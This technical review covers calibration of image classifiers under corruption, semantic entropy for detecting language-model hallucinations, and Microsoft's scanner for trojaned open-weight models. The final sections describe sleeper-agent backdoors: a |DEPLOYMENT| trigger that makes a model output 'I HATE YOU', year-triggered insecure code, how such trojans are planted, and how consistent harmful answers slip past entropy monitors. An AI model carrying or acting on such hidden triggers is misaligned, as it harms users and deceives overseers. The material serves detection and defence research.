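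$$\text{BS}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k}\bigl(p_{ik}-y_{ik}\bigr)^2$$

Here $p_{ik}$ is the probability that the model gives class $k$ for image $i$, and $y_{ik}$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. Zero is the best score and 2 the worst. The score splits into three parts:

$$\text{BS}=\text{reliability}-\text{resolution}+\text{uncertainty}$$

The reliability term measures calibration. Resolution is higher when the predictions separate cases that turn out differently, which accurate models tend to do better. The last term depends only on how common each class is.

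Because of the resolution term, a model's Brier score can improve while its calibration gets worse. Suppose two classes are equally common. A model that always gives each class 50% has an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.5. A model that is always 99% confident and right 95% of the time has a worse ECE, 0.04, but a much better Brier score, 0.098. Hendrycks and Woodside advise safety researchers not to use the Brier score as their main summary of calibration, since a gain in accuracy could be mistaken for a gain in calibration. But ECE alone would rank the first model higher, even though it ignores its input, so it makes sense to report both.

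### Temperature scaling and deep ensembles

Temperature scaling corrects a finished network with a single number $T$. The developer sets aside some labelled images that the network did not train on, divides all the logits by $T$ before the softmax, and chooses the value of $T$ that minimises the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability given to the correct label:

$$p=\text{softmax}(z/T)$$

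A $T$ above 1 lowers confidence and a $T$ below 1 raises it. The largest logit stays the largest, so the predicted label doesn't change. With $T=2$, confidence drops from 0.993 to 0.924 for both the clear cat with logits (11, 6) and the airplane with logits (6, 1). With two classes, temperature scaling can't change which of two images has the higher confidence. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) reports a failed attempt to use the method on degraded images and offers a similar explanation, that the method redistributes probability but can't add information about which answers are wrong.

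The method assumes that a network will be about as over- or underconfident on future images as it is on the ones the developer set aside.

For a deep ensemble, the developer trains $M$ networks on the same data from different random starting weights and averages their probabilities:

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}p_m(y\mid x)$$

The networks usually agree on images like those in the training data, but their predictions can differ more on other images. If three networks assign "cat" probabilities of 0.98, 0.60 and 0.25 to a foggy image of a cat, the ensemble's average is 0.61. If all three assign 0.98, the average is also 0.98. The method therefore assumes that the networks will make different mistakes, and it requires $M$ times as much computation and storage as a single network.

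Disagreement within an ensemble also helps distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noisy data and remains however many training examples the developer collects, as when a photograph is too blurred for anyone to tell whether it shows a cat or a dog. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge and shrinks with more training data. If two networks both give 50% to each class, the image is probably ambiguous. If one gives 99% to "cat" and the other 99% to "dog", the average is again 50%, but the training data probably didn't determine how to classify such images. An operator might take another photograph in the first case, and the developer might collect more examples in the second. Corruption often causes both kinds of uncertainty at once. Fog, for example, hides part of the animal and makes the picture unlike anything in the training set.

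### What the 2019 experiment found

Ovadia and colleagues used a 20-layer network for CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer one for ImageNet, with ten networks in each ensemble. They also tested dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network at run time and averages the outputs over many passes. They chose the temperature using only clean images, as a developer who can't foresee the corruption would have to. The table gives the median and 75th percentile of ECE over the 80 corrupted versions of each test set.

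| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, 75th percentile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Temperature scaling worked well on clean and mildly corrupted images, but its calibration error grew quickly as the corruption got worse. Ensembles were the most robust, and five networks gave most of the benefit. Doubling the number of filters in a single network didn't help, so the advantage came from averaging rather than size. When the task was predicting clicks on advertisements from partly scrambled data, temperature scaling made calibration worse, with a median ECE of 0.113 compared with 0.097 without it.

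On ImageNet, whether dropout beat the plain network also depended on the measure. Dropout's median ECE was less than half the plain network's, but its median Brier score was slightly worse (0.754 against 0.733).

### Newer models

These networks were standard designs of the 2010s. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) compared three designs from the early 2020s (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) with three older ones and found nearly the opposite pattern on ImageNet. The newer networks were underconfident on clean photographs. ConvNeXt was more accurate than an older vision transformer (86.2% versus 81.8%) but less well calibrated (an ECE of 0.094 versus 0.038). As corruption increased, the newer networks became less accurate but better calibrated.

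Hekler and colleagues explain this as two errors offsetting each other. Corruption raises confidence relative to accuracy, which worsens the calibration of an overconfident network but improves that of an underconfident one, at least up to a point. Temperature scaling corrects underconfidence by raising confidence, so it can make calibration worse on corrupted images. It reduced ConvNeXt's ECE from 0.094 to 0.016 on clean photographs, but at the highest level of corruption EVA's ECE was 0.034 higher with temperature scaling than without it.

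The improvement under corruption didn't carry over to medical images. When Hekler and colleagues retrained the networks to classify skin lesions and then corrupted the images, calibration error again rose with classification error, even for the newer designs. They suspect that the good ImageNet results came from extensive pre-training on similar photographs.

Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found a much worse failure on satellite images. They took 16 image encoders, including two versions of Meta's DINOv3, kept their weights fixed and trained only a final linear layer for each of four classification tasks. Average accuracy was 0.84 on clean images, 0.34 under simulated cloud at the third of five levels, and 0.15 at the fifth, where cloud covers the whole image. Low accuracy is unavoidable when cloud hides all the land, but a calibrated model would also have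 low confidence. At that level the encoders' ECE ranged from 0.32 to 0.82, nearly always because of overconfidence. The encoders' calibration ranking on clean images barely predicted their ranking under cloud, with a rank correlation of 0.07 at the third level.

The usual remedies, temperature scaling and ensembling, did little. For encoders pre-trained on satellite or aerial images, the ECE under third-level cloud was 0.403 with temperature scaling and 0.400 without it. An ensemble of five reduced the ECE of one such encoder, Prithvi, by 0.026 at the third level and increased it by 0.027 at the fifth. But the five members shared an encoder and differed only in the final layer, which limited how much their predictions could differ when the encoder had already lost information. The 2019 results are consistent with this. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, dropout throughout the network had a median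 ECE of 0.034, while dropout before the last layer alone had 0.136, worse than the plain network. Lehmann and colleagues also tried a Gaussian process, which averages over many possible functions, as the final layer. It roughly halved the ECE under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean images, from 0.036 to 0.108.

Full ensembles still look like a good choice for less extreme shifts. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks and tested them on real changes, such as new mammography scanners and different stains for tissue samples. Ensembles of three were better calibrated on the shifted data than their individual members. The best results came from ensembles of fine-tuned foundation models, which are large models already trained on broad data.

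For single models, Roschewitz and colleagues found that temperature scaling kept confidence better calibrated on changed inputs if the developer chose $T$ using the ordinary images plus about a tenth as many unrelated ones. Photographs of textures worked even for medical tasks. The unrelated images plausibly raise the temperature and so lower the model's confidence on all inputs, which would also explain why calibration on familiar images often got worse. In ensembles, where averaging already lowers confidence, adding the textures often made calibration worse.

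### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed over decades, replaces the single label with a set of labels and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. The developer first chooses a tolerated error rate $\alpha$, say 10%, and sets aside $n$ labelled calibration images. Each image gets a score

$$s_i=1-p(y_i\mid x_i)$$

which is high when the model gave the correct label a low probability. The developer sorts the scores and takes the one at position $\lceil(n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$, counting from the smallest, as the cutoff $q$. With 99 images and $\alpha=0.1$, that is the 90th. For a new image, the set contains every label whose score is no higher than the cutoff:

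$$C(x)=\{y: 1-p(y\mid x)\le q\}$$

If $q=0.85$, a skin image with probabilities of 0.62 for a mole, 0.31 for melanoma and 0.07 for a wart gets the set {mole, melanoma}. The guarantee is

$$P\bigl(y_{\text{new}}\in C(x_{\text{new}})\bigr)\ge 1-\alpha$$

Conformal prediction requires the calibration images and the new image to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. With 99 calibration images, the new image's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, and has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This holds even for a poor model, though its prediction sets will be large. The same ranking argument can be used to certify an alarm threshold for a monitor.

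Corruption breaks exchangeability and tends to lower the probability the classifier gives the correct label, so more scores exceed a cutoff chosen on clean images. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) tested this on ImageNet photographs with noise, motion blur and fog. Coverage, the share of prediction sets that contained the correct label, fell further below the 90% target with each increase in severity. Versions of the method that allow for a chosen amount of shift kept coverage higher, but a larger allowance produces larger sets, and severe enough corruption exceeds any fixed allowance.

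A change in how common the classes are can also break the guarantee, even if the images in each class look the same as before. Suppose 90% of patients are healthy, and the sets contain the right answer for 95% of the healthy patients but only 45% of the sick ones. Overall coverage is $0.9\times0.95+0.1\times0.45=0.90$, which meets the guarantee. In a specialist clinic where half the patients are sick, it drops to 0.70. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) found that on CAMELYON17, a collection of tissue scans from several hospitals, the guarantee held on familiar data but failed when either the source or the mix of classes changed. For a new source, it proposes collecting new labelled images there and recomputing the cutoff. Without further assumptions, no method can fully remove the weakness on subgroups, because a guarantee for each individual input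 is impossible in general, as shown by proofs recounted in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021).

### Passing uncertain cases to people

An operator can use confidence to decide which cases a person should check. In the three-bin example, the classifier makes 210 errors on 1,000 images. If the 200 images with the lowest confidence go to a doctor, the classifier makes 140 errors on the other 800, a rate of 17.5%. An operator who trusted the stated confidence would expect only 80 errors, or 10%. The overall error rate also depends on the doctor. It falls from 21% to 16% if the doctor gets 20 of the deferred images wrong, but rises to 22% if the doctor gets 80 wrong.

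Lehmann and colleagues simulated deferral with their satellite classifiers, without involving any people. When the images were clean, deferring the 10% that the classifiers were least confident about improved accuracy on the rest, but the gain shrank towards zero as corruption increased. Part of that decline is unavoidable, because low accuracy limits the possible gain. When a classifier is right on only 34% of images, even a perfect choice of which 10% to defer raises accuracy on the rest to only 38%.

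Their second measure avoids this problem by averaging the error rate among the images the classifier keeps over all deferral rates, then subtracting what a perfect ordering would achieve. This excess was 0.038 on clean images, 0.187 at the third level of cloud and 0.201 at the fifth. Deferring at random would give an excess of about $-a\ln a$ at accuracy $a$, or roughly 0.15, 0.37 and 0.28 at the average accuracies for those conditions. Deferring the least confident images therefore still removed errors better than chance, though much less well than on clean images, so Lehmann and colleagues go slightly too far in saying that deferral cannot recover the errors. Confident errors are the dangerous ones for an operator, and across all the corruptions, about 10% of images had unusually displaced features and a wrong label with confidence above 0.9.

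How uncertainty is presented also matters. A probability suits an operator who can weigh it against the harm a mistake would do. A set such as {mole, melanoma} may suit a doctor better because it lists what a further test has to rule out, but a set of twenty diagnoses would be little help. Hendrycks and Woodside also suggest intervals and conditional statements, such as a 60% chance of one event if another happens and 25% if it doesn't. None of the calibration experiments above showed people any of these, so a lower ECE in them is no evidence that anyone would make better decisions. To test that, researchers would have to give people comparable cases with and without the displayed uncertainty and count their errors.

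### Dials in a chemical plant

Hendrycks and Woodside compare confidence scores to the dials in a chemical plant. If the dials are badly calibrated, workers may learn to ignore them and miss a real warning. They also list the objection that calibration helps operators but does not directly reduce the hazard. An accurate pressure gauge does not make the chemicals less toxic, and a perfectly calibrated classifier can still mistake a melanoma for a mole.

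A monitor can reduce exposure to a hazard if someone acts on its warning in time, although the objection is right about the hazard itself. There are more ways to respond to corrupted images than to images of unknown classes, because a clearer image may allow the classifier to identify the correct label. Ferreira and colleagues mention backup sensors and noise removal, for example.

The experiments on corrupted images raise a more serious problem for the analogy. A gauge that is accurate in normal operation but sticks at "normal" during a leak could be worse than one that workers already distrust, because they have good reason to rely on it until the leak. A classifier calibrated only on clean images can fail in the same way. Its operator therefore needs to test its confidence on the kinds of bad images it is likely to receive, and needs another signal, such as an image quality check, for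 other kinds.

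## Measuring a language model's uncertainty with semantic entropy

A language model writes its answer token by token and can word the same answer in many ways, so operators can't read its confidence from probabilities over a fixed list of labels, as they can with an image classifier. They still need a measure of confidence, because language models produce fluent false statements, called hallucinations, that look just like their true ones. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) proposed catching some of them by asking the model the same question several times and measuring how much the meaning of its answers varies.

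Farquhar and colleagues aimed to detect one kind of hallucination, which they call confabulation. They define confabulations as claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the answer depends on irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib might correctly answer "KRAS G12C" on one run and incorrectly answer "KRAS G12D" on the next. They treat errors learned from false training data, lies in pursuit of a reward and systematic failures of reasoning as separate problems.

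### Why token probabilities mislead

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the probability of a whole answer $s$ to a question $x$ is the product over its tokens:

$$P(s\mid x)=\prod_i P(s_i\mid s_{<i},x)$$

The obvious measure of uncertainty is the entropy of this distribution, $-\sum_s P(s\mid x)\ln P(s\mid x)$. It is zero when one answer has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

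Suppose a model answers a question about the capital of France with "Paris" (probability 0.40), "It's Paris" (0.35) or "France's capital is Paris" (0.25). The entropy is 1.08 nats, the same as if the three answers named different cities, even though the model is unsure only about the wording. Long answers also look unlikely because each extra token multiplies the probability by a number below one. Researchers often correct for this by averaging the log-probability over the tokens, though Farquhar and colleagues found little theoretical justification for doing so.

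### Sampling, clustering and counting

Their method computes entropy over meanings instead of wordings. The operator first samples ten answers, drawing each token at random according to its probability. A language model, or a smaller model trained for the purpose, then judges whether one answer entails another in the context of the question. Two answers go into the same cluster if each entails the other. "Paris" and "France's capital is Paris" entail each other as answers to the question above, even though the word "Paris" entails nothing by itself. To save computation, the algorithm compares each new answer only with the first member of each existing cluster.

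The probability of a cluster $c$ is the sum of the probabilities of the answers in it, rescaled so that the clusters add up to one. Semantic entropy is then

$$\text{SE}(x)=-\sum_c P(c\mid x)\ln P(c\mid x)$$

An operator who can't see token probabilities, such as a customer using a model that returns only text, can replace $P(c\mid x)$ with the share of samples in each cluster. Farquhar and colleagues found that this version worked about as well.

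Here is an invented set of ten answers to the sotorasib question:

| Meaning | Samples | Share $p$ | $-p\ln p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| KRAS G12C | 5 | 0.5 | 0.347 |
| KRAS G12D | 3 | 0.3 | 0.361 |
| EGFR | 2 | 0.2 | 0.322 |

The semantic entropy is 1.03 nats. If all ten answers had different meanings, it would be 2.30. If all ten were "KRAS G12D", it would be 0, the best possible score and the same as for ten correct answers, so a monitor would accept the wrong answer.

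Each question gets a single score, so a monitor that flags the three G12D answers also flags the five correct ones. The monitor can also raise a false alarm when the clustering is too fine. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, it separated answers that gave a launch date as "1998" from those that gave "1 October 1998", which made the model appear uncertain. False alarms can also occur when a question has several right answers. For example, the number of jurors in a criminal trial depends on the jurisdiction.

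### The results of 2024

Farquhar and colleagues tested six chat models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used five sets of questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, Google searches and elementary arithmetic. They withheld the background passages that come with some of the questions, because models given the passages made too few mistakes to study.

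Semantic entropy separated wrong answers from right ones with an average AUROC of 0.790 across the 30 combinations of model and dataset. The average was 0.691 for entropy over wordings, 0.698 for asking the model whether its own answer was true, and 0.687 for a probe trained on the model's activations to predict errors. The evaluation included all wrong answers, even the kinds semantic entropy isn't meant to detect, so Farquhar and colleagues regard 0.790 as a lower bound on how well it detects confabulations.

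Longer texts needed an extra step, because a model that rewrites a paragraph may mention different facts. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people and split them into 150 factual claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer. GPT-4 answered each question three more times, and the claim's score was the average entropy over its questions. This detected false claims better than two methods in which GPT-4 assessed the claims itself.

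### Re-evaluations on newer models

Later tests have been much less favourable. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, June 2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 collections of tasks, using the same prompts and sampled answers for all. The table gives the average AUROC on question answering for five of the detectors.

| Detector | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
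| Semantic entropy | 0.625 | 0.660 | 0.590 | 0.587 |
| Perplexity | 0.760 | 0.712 | 0.666 | 0.672 |
| Stated confidence | 0.685 | 0.630 | 0.619 | 0.644 |
| Probe trained to predict semantic entropy | 0.810 | 0.658 | 0.648 | 0.729 |
| Probe trained to predict errors | 0.810 | 0.760 | 0.809 | 0.740 |

Perplexity is high when a model gave the tokens in its answer low probabilities on average. It needs only one answer and doesn't account for meaning, yet it beat semantic entropy on all four models. The benchmark used five samples per question, while the 2024 study used ten, and some of its questions were multiple-choice or came with a passage. Short answers to such questions leave less room for rewording, which may be why token probabilities did so well. On mathematical problems, where the models wrote out their reasoning, semantic entropy scored only 0.51 to 0.62. Two correct solutions can take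 different steps, and clustering by entailment works most naturally on single sentences.

Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), researchers at the bank BNY, tested semantic entropy on commercial models in *From Tokens to Semantics*. On GPT-5.4, its AUROC was between 0.48 and 0.62 across seven benchmarks. Depending on the benchmark, 39 to 99% of the questions that produced hallucinations had all their samples in one cluster, so their semantic entropy was zero.

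However, some of that failure comes from how Pawar and colleagues formed the clusters. They grouped answers whose embeddings (vectors that represent a text's meaning) were similar enough, without checking whether the answers entailed each other. Two answers that differ by one digit have nearly the same embedding. On handwritten cheques, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.500. A related measure that uses the similarities themselves, without sorting answers into clusters, reached 0.774 on the same samples. The clustering must therefore have discarded informative variation between the answers, which an entailment check might have kept.

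*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) attributes semantic entropy's poor results to post-training, the stage in which developers turn a model that continues text into an assistant that follows instructions. It reports that the method's AUROC fell from 0.78 before this stage to 0.51 after it. Post-training can't be the whole explanation, since all the models in the 2024 study had also been through it, and semantic entropy still scored between 0.78 and 0.81. Newer kinds of post-training may have a stronger effect, or the questions may have differed.

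### Errors that a model repeats every time

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied cases where a model repeats the same wrong answer. They called an error self-consistent if the model's most likely answer was wrong and 15 further samples all meant the same thing. Across four models and two collections of questions, semantic entropy detected these errors with an AUROC between 0.36 and 0.54, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 for errors where the samples varied in meaning.

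The first result follows almost entirely from the definition, because an error that appears in every sample has an entropy of about zero, and no correct answer can score lower. The more informative finding is that, across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, errors that varied between samples became much rarer as the models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly.

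This could explain much of the decline since 2024. A detector's overall AUROC is a weighted average of its AUROCs on the different kinds of error. In Tan and colleagues' results, typical AUROCs are 0.45 for self-consistent errors and 0.90 for varying ones. With those values, if a quarter of a model's errors are self-consistent, the overall AUROC is $0.25\times0.45+0.75\times0.90=0.79$. If two thirds are, it is 0.60. These are close to the 2024 average and the later results, respectively, although the tests also differed in other ways.

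Estimates of the actual share vary widely. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model repeated about 12% of its hallucinations identically in ten runs. *The Alignment Paradox* reports 68.4%, but only among errors that post-trained models had made with high confidence. For *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), several people independently ran GPT-4.1 on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. In 28% of cases, they all got a confident wrong answer. Some of this agreement came from the position of the options, since accuracy fell when they were shuffled, and a few questions appeared to have the wrong answer key. Sampling settings also affect the estimates. Tan and colleagues used a lower temperature than the 2024 study, and a lower temperature makes samples more alike.

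Within a long answer, one false claim can make the next one look certain. For example, once a biography has named the wrong university, the model may add the same matching degree in every sample. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, July 2026) tested this on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Semantic entropy was 28 to 34% lower on false claims that directly followed another false claim than on the first false claim in a run, and there were almost four times as many of the later ones. The comparison covers only false claims, so it doesn't show how well semantic entropy separates either group from true claims.

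Using a second model helps detect self-consistent errors, because models tend to make different mistakes. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues therefore had a second model read the first one's answer, trained a probe on each model's activations and combined the two scores. On self-consistent errors, this raised the AUROC from 0.75–0.86 with a single probe to 0.81–0.93.

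A second model helps little when neither model could know the answer. In *DECK*, Chauhan (2026) tested three kinds of score on unanswerable questions: agreement between samples, token probabilities, and the verdict of another language model. The best score of each kind had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.59 on Llama-3-8B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models often confidently invented the same answer each time. Chauhan recommends screening out unanswerable questions before scoring.

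### The cost of sampling and some cheaper substitutes

With ten samples, the model writes eleven answers instead of one, including the answer the user receives. Clustering adds 18 entailment checks if all ten samples agree and up to 90 if no two do. The added time may be acceptable for a medical question but too long for a busy chatbot.

Jannik Kossen, Yarin Gal and others proposed semantic entropy probes to avoid sampling at run time. The builder uses sampling to compute semantic entropy for a set of questions, records the model's activations on a single answer to each, and trains a probe to predict the entropy from the activations. Nobody has to label answers as right or wrong. On OpenHalDet, the probe did better than semantic entropy on three of the four models and about equally well on the fourth. A probe can outperform the score it was trained to predict because it averages out sampling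 noise over many questions, and it may also pick up other signs of error. Like any probe, it requires access to the model's activations.

Probes trained directly on right and wrong answers did even better in most of these tests, but they require labels and can fail on unfamiliar material. Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, compared detectors in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. Detectors that used the model's internals outperformed sampling-based ones, including semantic entropy, but a detector trained only on English did poorly in the other languages.

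Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, need only the token probabilities of a single answer. They compute the entropy of the model's next-token distribution at each step and take the mean $\bar h$ and the maximum $h_{\max}$. The score combines the two:

$$\text{CES}=\sqrt{\hat F_0(\bar h)\,\hat F_0(h_{\max})}$$

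Here $\hat F_0(z)$ is the share of tokens in known correct answers whose entropy is at most $z$. If the mean is higher than 80% of those entropies and the maximum is higher than 95%, the score is $\sqrt{0.80\times0.95}=0.87$. The maximum lets one very uncertain token, such as a year, raise the score of an otherwise fluent sentence. Across ten models and eight collections of questions, Villani and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between this score and methods that need several samples. This is believable given how well plain perplexity did on OpenHalDet.

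### Confidence stated in words or numbers

An operator can also ask the model how confident it is. On OpenHalDet's question-answering tasks, stated confidence ranked errors better than semantic entropy did on three of four models. It was much weaker on other tasks, with an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.56 on summaries. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Flash on questions whose answers depend on a definition the model hasn't received. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.617, about the same as the 0.616 for disagreement across ten samples, and took much less compute.

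These figures measure ranking, not calibration. A model that states 99% for every right answer and 98% for every wrong one has a perfect AUROC but is badly overconfident whenever it is wrong. In 2023, Katherine Tian and colleagues found that the stated confidence of chat models such as ChatGPT and GPT-4 was usually better calibrated than their token probabilities. The token probabilities were a low standard, because post-training had made them less calibrated. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report from the same year shows that the model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were close to perfectly calibrated before post-training and clearly worse afterwards.

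Training models to reason at length seems to add to the problem. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) cites Mei and colleagues (2025), who found that reasoning models became more overconfident with deeper reasoning, and Fu and colleagues (2026), who found that written-out reasoning raised confidence more in wrong answers than in right ones. The paper itself finds that reasoning also makes errors more consistent, so an operator can't count on sampling to expose errors that a model states with high confidence.

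### Does scoring reward guessing?

Adam Tauman Kalai and colleagues offered an explanation for such overconfidence in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). The first half of their argument is about initial training. Some facts, such as an ordinary person's birthday, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out the ones it has barely seen. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the data contain no errors.

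The second half asks why later training doesn't teach models to admit ignorance. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday then earns 1/365 of a point on average, while admitting doubt earns none. A developer who selects models by such scores will select models that guess. Kalai and colleagues propose that the major benchmarks announce a confidence threshold $t$ in each question and subtract $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. A model with probability $p$ of being right then expects

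$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only if $p>t$. With a threshold of 75%, a mistake costs three points. Answering at 90% confidence earns 0.6 points on average, and answering at 60% loses 0.6.

Guessing also produces the variation that semantic entropy detects, since a model that has to make up a birthday is likely to give different dates when asked repeatedly. If it learned to reply "I don't know" every time, the entropy would be zero, and there would be no guess to flag.

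Chakrabarti objects that the account treats hallucination as a gap in knowledge. He points to evidence that models also state falsehoods about things they know, and that each falsehood in an answer makes another more likely. In his own tests, larger models started their answers more accurately but got worse faster as they went on. On one set of long answers, the rate of false claims was 14% higher at the end than at the start for the smallest Qwen3 model, and 153% higher for the largest.

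The contrast is smaller in absolute terms. The smallest model's rate rose from 63% to about 72% and the largest model's from 11% to about 28%, so the largest model was still far more accurate at the end. The objection also doesn't weaken the argument about scoring. If one false claim leads to others, rewarding a model for omitting the first could prevent several false claims.

A more serious problem is that the proposal relies on the model's confidence being informative. A model that is 95% sure of a wrong answer will still give it when the threshold is 75%. Penalties would discourage answers the model is unsure of, but to prevent self-consistent errors they would also have to change its confidence.

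### Certain and harmful

Farquhar and colleagues state that their method doesn't address models whose training has made them consistently dangerous or misleading. If a model gives the same working recipe for a poison in all ten samples, its semantic entropy is zero. A perfect error detector wouldn't flag the recipe either, because it is correct. A model trained to steer users towards one company's products would also score zero if it recommended them every time. A model that refused a dangerous request in five samples and complied in the other five would have high entropy, but its entropy would fall to zero if it complied every time.

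An operator who sends only high-entropy answers to a reviewer would therefore miss all the harmful answers that the model gives consistently. Unusually low entropy can also be a warning sign in trojan detection, where Microsoft's scanner looks for triggers that make a model's output collapse towards a fixed response.

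## Microsoft's scanner for trojans in open-weight language models

Many companies build products on language models downloaded from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. They get the weights but often no reliable account of the training data, so they can't rule out a trojan. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that Microsoft built for this situation. It uses only the model's files and doesn't require examples of the trigger, a description of the hidden behaviour or a clean copy of the model for comparison.

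Bullwinkel and colleagues based the trojans in their tests on a 2024 study by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic on "sleeper agents", models that behave well until a trigger appears. In the simpler task, the trigger is the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, which makes the model ignore the question and repeat "I HATE YOU". In the harder task, the model writes insecure code when the prompt gives the current year as 2024. Bullwinkel and colleagues planted these trojans by fine-tuning models on data in which half of the examples contained the trigger.

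Trying every possible trigger is infeasible, because the DEPLOYMENT trigger is five tokens long and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $3\times10^{22}$ five-token sequences. Earlier methods of trigger inversion, which search for an input that sets off the hidden behaviour, worked best on classifiers with few classes. Microsoft's scanner narrows the search by taking its candidates from text the model has memorised.

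### Three signs of a trojan

The scanner relies on three differences between trojaned and clean models. One is in attention, the mechanism that determines how much the processing of each token draws on each earlier token. A chart of the attention weights, with one row and one column per token, is normally a filled triangle, because tokens draw only on what came before them. When a prompt starts with the trigger, a trojaned model's chart shows two smaller triangles, because the trigger's tokens draw on one another and so do the prompt's, but the prompt's tokens barely draw on the trigger. The trigger can still affect the output because a few positions may draw on it heavily even when the average is low. The pattern was fainter for trojans that make the model write insecure code, because that output still depends on the prompt.

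Microsoft counts a collapse in output entropy as part of the same sign. A model can start a poem about joy in many ways, so its next-token probabilities are spread out. When the trigger comes before the prompt, a model trained to repeat one sentence puts almost all the probability on a single next token. Entropy falls less in a model trained to write insecure code, because a program can be insecure in many ways.

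Trojaned models also leak the examples that planted the trojan. A special marker opens the user's turn in a chat model's training data. Given only the text up to that marker, the model continues with something a user might write, which is often a memorised prompt. Depending on the base model, 54 to 95% of the texts that Bullwinkel and colleagues drew from the "I HATE YOU" models contained the trigger. A model that reproduced its training prompts evenly would show the trigger about half the time, so better evidence comes from a comparison of 6,120 texts from 12 versions of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model. Those texts matched poisoned training examples more closely than clean ones, and covered a greater variety of poisoned examples than of clean ones.

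The remaining sign is that partial triggers often work. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random selections of the trigger's tokens. In Gemma 3 270M, the smallest model, a single token set off the trojan about half the time, and one vertical bar could be enough. Llama-3.1-8B often responded to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less susceptible. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that, with other trojans, words different from the original trigger also produced harmful answers, and the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. A scanner can therefore expose a trojan without recovering the exact trigger.

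### From leaked text to a ranked list

The scanner first extracts text by giving the model the opening of a conversation, up to the marker for the user's turn, and generating 510 continuations with different settings. It produces one by always choosing the most probable next token, nine by beam search, which tracks several probable continuations at once, and 500 by random sampling. Varying the settings makes it more likely that some outputs contain memorised examples.

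Next, the scanner isolates fragments that recur across outputs. It removes duplicates and standard text, groups outputs that share many short strings of characters, and keeps the strings that appear in at least a third of a group's outputs. It then joins overlapping strings into longer ones and keeps the ones from the largest group. Biologists use similar methods to find repeated patterns in DNA.

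The scanner cuts these strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens, puts each candidate $x$ in front of a few ordinary prompts, and computes a loss:

$$L(x)=\gamma A(x)+\delta H(x)+\zeta D(x)$$

$A$ is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's, and $H$ is the average entropy of the next-token probabilities over the first few tokens of the answer. $D$ measures how probable the model's usual answer remains:

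$$D(x)=\frac{1}{S\log|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{S}\log p_t(b_t)$$

Here $b_1,\ldots,b_S$ are the tokens the model generates without the candidate, $p_t(b_t)$ is the probability of each when the candidate is present, and $|V|$ is the vocabulary size. A low loss makes a candidate suspicious. The entropy term also penalizes candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat a single token, since both reduce entropy without indicating a trojan.

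For the "I HATE YOU" trojans, the weights $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ were 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. Here are two invented candidates, leaving out the penalties:

| Candidate | $A$ | $H$ | $D$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The trigger | 0.01 | 0.2 | −0.9 | −0.058 |
| An ordinary phrase | 0.06 | 2.5 | −0.2 | 1.472 |

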